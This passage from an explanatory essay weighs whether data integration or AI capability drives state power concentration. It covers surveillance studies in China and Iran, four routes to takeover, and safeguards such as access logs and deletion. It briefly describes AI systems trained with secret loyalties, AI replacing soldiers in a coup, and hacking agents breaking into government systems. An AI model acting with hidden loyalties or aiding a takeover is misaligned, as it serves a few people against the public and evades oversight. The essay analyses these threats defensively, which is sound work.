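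Xu could count arrests for the second phase, which installed street cameras. The ministry and provinces chose 660 pilot counties in three waves, and Xu compared them with other counties using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. Between 2006 and 2017, a pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year once its cameras were working. This is a large relative increase, since the average county detained 0.13 a year, but it amounts to only about 60 additional prisoners a year across all the pilot counties.

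The list of prisoners is incomplete, and human rights groups may have heard about cases more easily in the cities that got cameras. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to avoid the cameras, but he could not test either explanation.

### Facial recognition and bad weather

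The study of facial recognition by Beraja and colleagues covers systems that local police bought between 2013 and 2019. Police tended to buy more after unrest, so places with more of the technology would tend to have more protests even if it worked. To get around this, they looked at how places responded to weather that tends to encourage unrest. They predicted unrest in each area from 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the prediction held less well where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

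Measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much something typically varies, the results give

$$\text{effect of weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23A$$

where A is how far an area's earlier purchases were above the average. An area one standard deviation above it had an effect of 0.69 instead of 0.92, a reduction of about a quarter. When Beraja and colleagues measured facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was about 60 per cent. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

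The result for cameras suggests that data is not always the limiting factor. Police with cameras already had footage, but it seems to have reduced unrest only when they could also recognise the people in it. However, a facial recognition contract can pay for data as well as a model. One contract in Heilongjiang province was meant to expand the police's identity records and required a system covering at least 30 million people. Model capability and access to identity data therefore varied together in the study.

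The basic estimate is also fairly uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it becomes stronger after adjusting for population. The technology was not randomly assigned, so police forces that bought more of it may have differed in other ways. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments. The unrest figures come from news reports, so a police force that became better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them.

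Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits were desk officers. This suggests that the technology replaced some patrols but created work for people who could use its results. Neither their study nor Xu's isolates the effect of integration, which would require comparing forces with the same staff, software and powers but different access to one another's records.

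### Cameras and force in Iran

Iran used cameras to enforce its rule that women cover their hair, which many were openly breaking. Protests broke out in 2022 when Mahsa Amini died in custody after police arrested her over her headscarf. The government afterwards installed cameras to identify women with uncovered hair. If a woman was in a car, the police could look up the number plate and text the owner.

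Iran's police could send messages much more easily than they could punish people. In June 2023 they said they had sent almost a million warnings about unveiled women in cars and had ordered about 133,000 owners to temporarily stop using their vehicles. They said they had confiscated only 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 warnings. An order to keep a car off the road is easy to send, but somebody has to check whether the owner obeys. Many women continued to appear in public without a headscarf.

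In January 2026 the government faced a far larger challenge when millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras could not keep people off the streets and that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Identifying protesters helps the police arrest them later, but it does not disperse a crowd. The cameras may have helped with arrests after the uprising, and we do not know how many people stayed home for fear of being identified.

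### When staff are the limit

The number of staff is most likely to limit state control when a penalty must be carried out in person, such as an arrest, a search or constant watching. More data and better models can help officials choose whom to visit and when, as with the petitioner's ticket, but only until those officials are fully occupied. A mass protest can suddenly occupy them all because they have to respond to thousands of people at once.

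Automatic sanctions can largely remove this limit if refusing someone a service or benefit is itself the punishment. The person must need something the government controls and have to pass a check to get it, and the list must reach whoever does the checking. A government that wanted to punish Keller could stop her food benefit by changing one field in the SNAP database, and could do the same to 100,000 other donors with little more effort. China's debtor blacklist works similarly when it stops people from buying plane tickets.

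Automatic penalties still require some staff work. Border guards and notaries have to check people, but they would be at their desks anyway, so each added name takes little extra time. Mistakes also create work if the government is willing to correct them. Telangana's cancelled ration cards led to more than 200,000 applications for officials to review. A government that cares little about errors can avoid most of this work by ignoring complaints.

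Once staffing no longer limits control, it depends more on whether records are connected and whether officials are allowed to use them to punish people. Russia is a fairly clear example. Its border guards could enforce a travel ban only when the summons appeared on their screens, and they could do nothing about a man who stayed at home and never applied for anything.

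## What the evidence means for accounts of AI-enabled power concentration

Even Russia's automatic travel bans need border guards to enforce them. Writers who fear that AI will concentrate state power mostly expect it to make the cooperation of people like these guards unnecessary. They describe four ways power could become concentrated: a coup, a takeover by an elected leader, a police state that nobody can remove, and a slow loss of citizens' influence. Linked administrative records are central to some of these accounts and almost irrelevant to others.

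### A coup with few accomplices

Seizing a state has always taken many people, because soldiers have to occupy the ministries and officials have to obey whoever controls them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power with far fewer supporters if AI did this work. A head of state might insist on military systems that obey no one else. A developer might train secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys, or a few people might keep the best AI for hacking and strategy to themselves. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to carry out their orders.

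Suppose a plot needs n people, and each has a probability r of refusing in a way that exposes it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If r is 1 per cent, a plot that needs 500 people has a 0.7 per cent chance of staying hidden, and one that needs 20 has an 82 per cent chance. Soldiers watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so large plots are more likely to stay hidden than the formula suggests. Reducing the number of people needed would still help the plotters a great deal.

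Joined records would not help coup plotters much in seizing power, but would help them keep it. To seize power, plotters need to know who commands which unit and where the ministers are, and a staff directory contains most of that. Myanmar's army seized power with only paper population records, and needed a searchable register afterwards to find the people resisting it.

### An elected leader working from inside

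An elected leader who wants to concentrate power already controls the ministries, but has to weaken those who could take that control away, including courts, newspapers, opposition parties and voters. Leaders can do much of this without linking administrative records. After 2010, Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution and redraw the electoral districts, and neither change required records on individual voters.

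A leader who wants to penalise many opponents individually needs records of who they are. Several million Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez, and in 2004 the government distributed the list of signers throughout the bureaucracy. Officials could look a person up by identity number. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel, Daniel Ortega and Francisco Rodríguez matched the list to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points after the list came out. Officials who were willing to use the list could penalise signers without AI.

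Voter screening works the same way and can shift an election even if it makes many errors. Suppose a rule removes 50,000 eligible voters from a state's roll, and 60 per cent of them would have voted for the opposition. The opposition loses 30,000 votes and the government loses 20,000, a net shift of 10,000. Margins of that size have decided elections in large states. The rule only has to be slightly more likely to remove opponents than supporters. This would require a bulk search like SAVE's, though nothing shows that any state has used SAVE this way.

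Better models might also help such a leader get around the laws and customs that stop a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning against the population. Amodei points out that a government could do this because AI tools need so few operators. If a government illegally orders an AI system to read opponents' messages, for example, there is no analyst who might leak the order.

Linked records and automatic penalties also do work that people might refuse to do, so governments could replace some human cooperation with ordinary databases long before they had capable AI.

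### Repression that lasts

According to Amodei, autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, because most people will only go so far in treating others cruelly. A government that used AI instead of people for surveillance and armed force would not have this limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, meaning one from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

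Surveillance has always used a lot of labour, but language models can now do much of the listening. Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, notes that East Germany could record conversations with machines but needed officers to listen to the tapes. It had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one officer, regular informer or part-time spy for every 6.5.

Joined records help more with finding people than with predicting who will dissent. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system in its underground, as a quicker way to pay fares, but it also draws on passport and local government databases. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Some past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of big holidays, when no protest was under way. The police didn't need to predict new dissidents because they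 were working from a list of old ones, but they did need a good recognition model to pick those faces out of a crowd.

Whether such a regime lasts is a separate question. Dictatorships have ended because the army changed sides, the country lost a war or the ruler died. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan emphasized succession, since the Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian under the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao. A complete file on every citizen does not ensure that a ruler's successor shares the ruler's beliefs. It can help the ruler watch generals and officials, but somebody still has to act on the information. AI that replaced guards would do more to keep a regime in power, though Gunitsky argues that the ruler would then depend on the engineers who maintain it.

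Weber doubts that staff are scarce. Iran's Basij militia alone had about one million members in 2022, in a country of 89 million. Weber thinks China stands out for its technology rather than for the size of its police. Iran's experience partly supports the doubt about scarcity, because its government had enough people to suppress the uprising of January 2026, but it still needed those people to do so.

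### The slow loss of citizens' leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how power could concentrate without anyone planning it. Governments look after citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and the everyday obedience that makes laws work. That dependence gave states a reason to build schools and extend the vote. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that reason disappears. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. Elections might continue while their results mattered less and less.

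A state that kept its records in separate databases would lose its need for taxpayers just as fast as one that combined them.

Records also matter later in the process, if people can no longer earn a living. The most obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, whereas citizens used to have leverage over the state. Ruth Keller would miss her food benefit today, but she also has wages. If nearly all her income came from the state, the official who controlled the payment list could ruin her by changing one entry. The same joined records would give a government much more power over a population that lived on public payments.

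This route also depends most on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or not, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did most of the work, governments would still need them.

### Simple rules or capable agents

The best argument that data is the limit is that simple rules applied to joined records have already caused harm. They helped to fill the camps in Xinjiang and produced false Robodebt bills in Australia. Sania and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current risk instead of waiting to see what the most advanced models can do. No one has yet carried out a coup with AI soldiers, so accounts that rest on model capability have no comparable record of harm.

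That record is biased, however, because it comes from years before capable agents existed and so could not have shown them to be dangerous. The sample is also small, and Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, cautions that a study of six systems cannot be generalized to all the AI that governments use.

On the other hand, usable data is scarce almost entirely because preparing it is tedious or because someone refuses access. AI agents can do the tedious work. Language models already match messy records cheaply, and an agent could also write the software that connects two agencies' systems and handle the cases that do not fit. If someone refuses access, an agent could break in. Amodei expects sufficiently powerful AI to be able to get into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list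 everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never said so outright. False positives would be much less of a problem for such a list than for a list of future terrorists, because disagreeing with a government is common.

A government that lacks administrative files is limited in what it can do with AI models. A capable enough hacking agent would remove that limit, because the government could take the files without the tax office's cooperation. Part of this capability is already close. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

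But a government seldom needs to hack its own tax office, because ministers can usually order the files to be opened. The law and the fear of exposure hold them back. Stealing a file breaks the same law and produces evidence that a benefit office would struggle to use openly, because Keller could ask an appeal tribunal where it came from. Hacking is more useful for getting information that no ministry holds, such as private messages. Weber describes how officials in Zambia failed to get into the phones of political opponents until engineers from the Chinese company Huawei helped them. The officials lacked the necessary skill, which AI could supply.

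The arguments about data integration and AI capability apply to different uses of state power. To cut off a benefit or cancel a registration, a government needs the right record and permission to use it, and a better AI model adds little. But however well its ministries share their files, it can't read a million private conversations or clear a square without soldiers unless it has capable AI.

### How fast governments would adopt it

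In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish the invention of a method from its spread through society, which may require organisations, customs and laws to change. According to Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, and point to hospital systems that were meant to predict sepsis but often failed in real use.

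The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that many people are not careful at all. Its example is a chatbot built into a large social network. The owner released an untested update, and the chatbot posted violent abuse for hours before briefly going offline. Millions of people still asked it for facts afterwards. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make estimates based on today's systems useless.

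Governments have connected their records slowly where many offices had to agree and quickly where one authority could order it. China's ministries are still struggling to connect theirs, while DHS rebuilt SAVE in two months without waiting for the required notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutional caution assumes that organisations suffer when their systems fail. That was not true of the police in Xinjiang, and a leader who wants to take over a state will begin by removing the officials who insist on testing. Institutional caution is therefore real, but it offers the least protection against the people most likely to abuse these systems.

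If most ministries are slow to adopt capable AI agents, the case that data integration matters is stronger, because the government will depend for longer on ordinary software and whatever records it can join.

### Timing and warning signs

In any country that already has a common identifier, the government could start screening voters and cutting benefits within months of an order. A coup with few human accomplices won't be possible until AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and the state of a country's databases doesn't help predict when that will be. Mass repression is possible now for governments with enough willing staff, and would become possible for others as AI took over the work of such staff.

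Forecasts of misuse deserve less trust than forecasts of capability. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like in 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's website, AI as Normal Technology, his predictions about the technology were very accurate, but those about its social effects mostly were not, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

The signs to watch for differ as well. Before a takeover by an elected leader that relies on records, we might see

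- an order that takes away an agency's right to refuse a request for data
- a link between databases that starts working before the public notice appears
- a list made for one purpose that acquires a penalty for something else, as Moscow's fare system did

Data integration programs are fairly easy to see in a democracy because the law requires agencies to publish notices and courts publish their rulings. Preparations for a coup would be secret, though outsiders might notice that one person controls police or army systems, or that a leader's office has much better AI than the courts and the legislature do.

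For the gradual route, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how large a role AI has in making policy and running the security forces, how complicated legislation has become, and whether voting still changes what governments do. The share of public revenue that comes from taxing people's work would also be useful to track, since the argument depends on it.

### What each safeguard would stop

No single safeguard covers all four routes. The table compares the main proposals.

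| Safeguard | What it would hinder | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal separation of records | Mass screening of voters, donors or benefit claimants | Coups; requests about a few named people; repeal by a loyal legislature |
| Access logs | An official snooping alone | Searches that a leader has approved |
| Deletion dates | Searches far into the past | Files that must stay current, such as addresses and tax |
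| Limits on bought data | Tracking phones without a warrant | Everything in the government's own files |
| Limits on model access and use | Reading messages in bulk; replacing analysts and soldiers | Simple rules on joined records |
| Court control of autonomous weapons | A small group using force by itself | Penalties that need no force |

Access logs don't work as a safeguard if nobody can tell whether the reasons recorded in them are legitimate. Police who search Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras must record why, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found entries so vague that audits were useless. A system that rejected any search without a valid case number would be harder to misuse. Flock also sells to businesses and residents' associations. Federal agencies have used informal arrangements with local police to get around state laws on the data. Bernard observes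 that safeguards existing mainly on paper were a bigger problem in the American and Israeli systems than in the Chinese and Russian ones, where governments made less effort to appear restrained.

Deletion is more reliable, since nobody can search a record that no longer exists. If a camera network keeps readings for 30 days, an official can see Keller's car at the clinic on four or five Thursdays. With five years of readings, the official could see it there on about 260, enough to show when the visits began. Sania and colleagues recommend fixed retention limits and strict rules on sharing between agencies.

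Rules about existing files also don't cover data that a government has not collected yet. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to that much conversation in the past, but AI could transcribe it and work out most citizens' loyalties. In the June essay, Amodei proposes a ban on buying Americans' data in bulk for domestic surveillance, and suggests giving anyone facing action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's own. That access might have helped the people who received Robodebt letters, since a good model could have spotted the averaging error in seconds, but it would not have helped people in Xinjiang, because they had no tribunal to take such evidence to.

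Limits on AI models work best against routes to concentrated power that require the most capable models. Courts could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, as Amodei suggests, and developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders test it for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues want. These limits do little to stop a government that only needs to compare two lists. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would slow its most ambitious AI projects but would hardly have affected IJOP's simple rules.

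A company's customers also limit how far its own rules reach. The Decoder notes that Anthropic supplies Claude through partners such as Palantir, whose software ICE uses to track down migrants. It acknowledges that this does not break Amodei's rule against domestic mass surveillance. Under that rule, tracking people the government already wants to deport counts as ordinary enforcement, however many there are.

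### What separation costs

The people harmed by keeping government records separate are often poor. Without a match to the SNAP rolls, for example, parents would have to apply for free school meals, and some would not. Separate records also cost the government money. For years the US Treasury could not check its payments against the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths. Congress then gave it access for three years, and in January 2025 the Treasury reported that the check had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months.

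Both examples require only a yes-or-no answer. The school needs to know whether a child is on the SNAP list, and the Treasury needs to know whether a payee is dead. Neither needs the rest of the file. Governments may therefore be able to get most of the benefit of joining records without letting anyone assemble a dossier on Keller, although nobody seems to have measured how much of that benefit would be lost.

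A strict rule on separating data makes new kinds of fraud harder to find. An investigator looking for a ring of false claimants may not know in advance which fields matter, and so wants to search everything. The rule would let some of these rings escape. The loss may be small, as with the telephone claims Brookings described, but it will vary between benefit systems.

A safeguard is also harder to keep in place when it blocks useful work. Kulveit and colleagues write that the more value limits on AI sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The same is true of limits on data. If a law stops the Treasury from checking whether payees are dead, the next government has a popular reason to repeal it, and perhaps to repeal more useful protections at the same time. Allowing a few narrow checks by statute could make it easier to defend keeping agencies' data separate in general.

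### Taking a joined database apart

Governments can undo some data integration. Britain abolished its new identity card scheme in 2010, and contractors then destroyed about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes from its National Identity Register. This was fairly easy because only about 15,000 people were on the register and few offices relied on it.

Sania and colleagues compared six systems, of which city officials had formally dismantled only one, SlimmeCheck, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud. Auditors had found bias in it, and the city's own tests showed it did worse than the existing method. Those published results let officials drop it without much embarrassment. But SlimmeCheck only scored applications, and the city still needed its welfare records to pay people. Flock's network would be much harder to remove because it operates in more than 6,000 cities and no single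 authority can switch it off.

The design affects how easily a government can undo data integration. It can end a search system by cutting the links, provided users have not saved the results. Shutting down a pooled database still leaves copies with every agency that received one, in backups, and in any lists staff made from it. States likewise kept SAVE's results after the court shut it down. Besides helping to detect snooping, access logs may be the only record of who has a copy.

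Some effects of linking records would remain even after careful deletion. If several agencies have added the same identity number to their files, a later government can quickly link those files again. Penalties can also outlast the data behind them, because a cancelled registration stays cancelled until somebody restores it. A new government would need the old records to find and help the people affected, which is a reason not to delete everything at once. An independent court or archive could hold a sealed copy.

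Inherited records are more useful to a later ruler than inherited models. Any government with money can rent or download a capable model within a day, and models soon go out of date. A population register takes years to build, as Myanmar's junta discovered, and the parents, birth dates and fingerprints it records do not change.

Afghanistan shows how data collected for a sensible administrative purpose can become dangerous when a new regime takes over. The US-backed government kept a payroll database for its army and police, partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for nonexistent soldiers. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that the database held about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of recruits' fathers and uncles and of the tribal elders who had vouched for them. When the Taliban took Kabul that August, they were left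 with a list of people who had fought them and of relatives who might be hiding those people. It is unclear how much they have used it.
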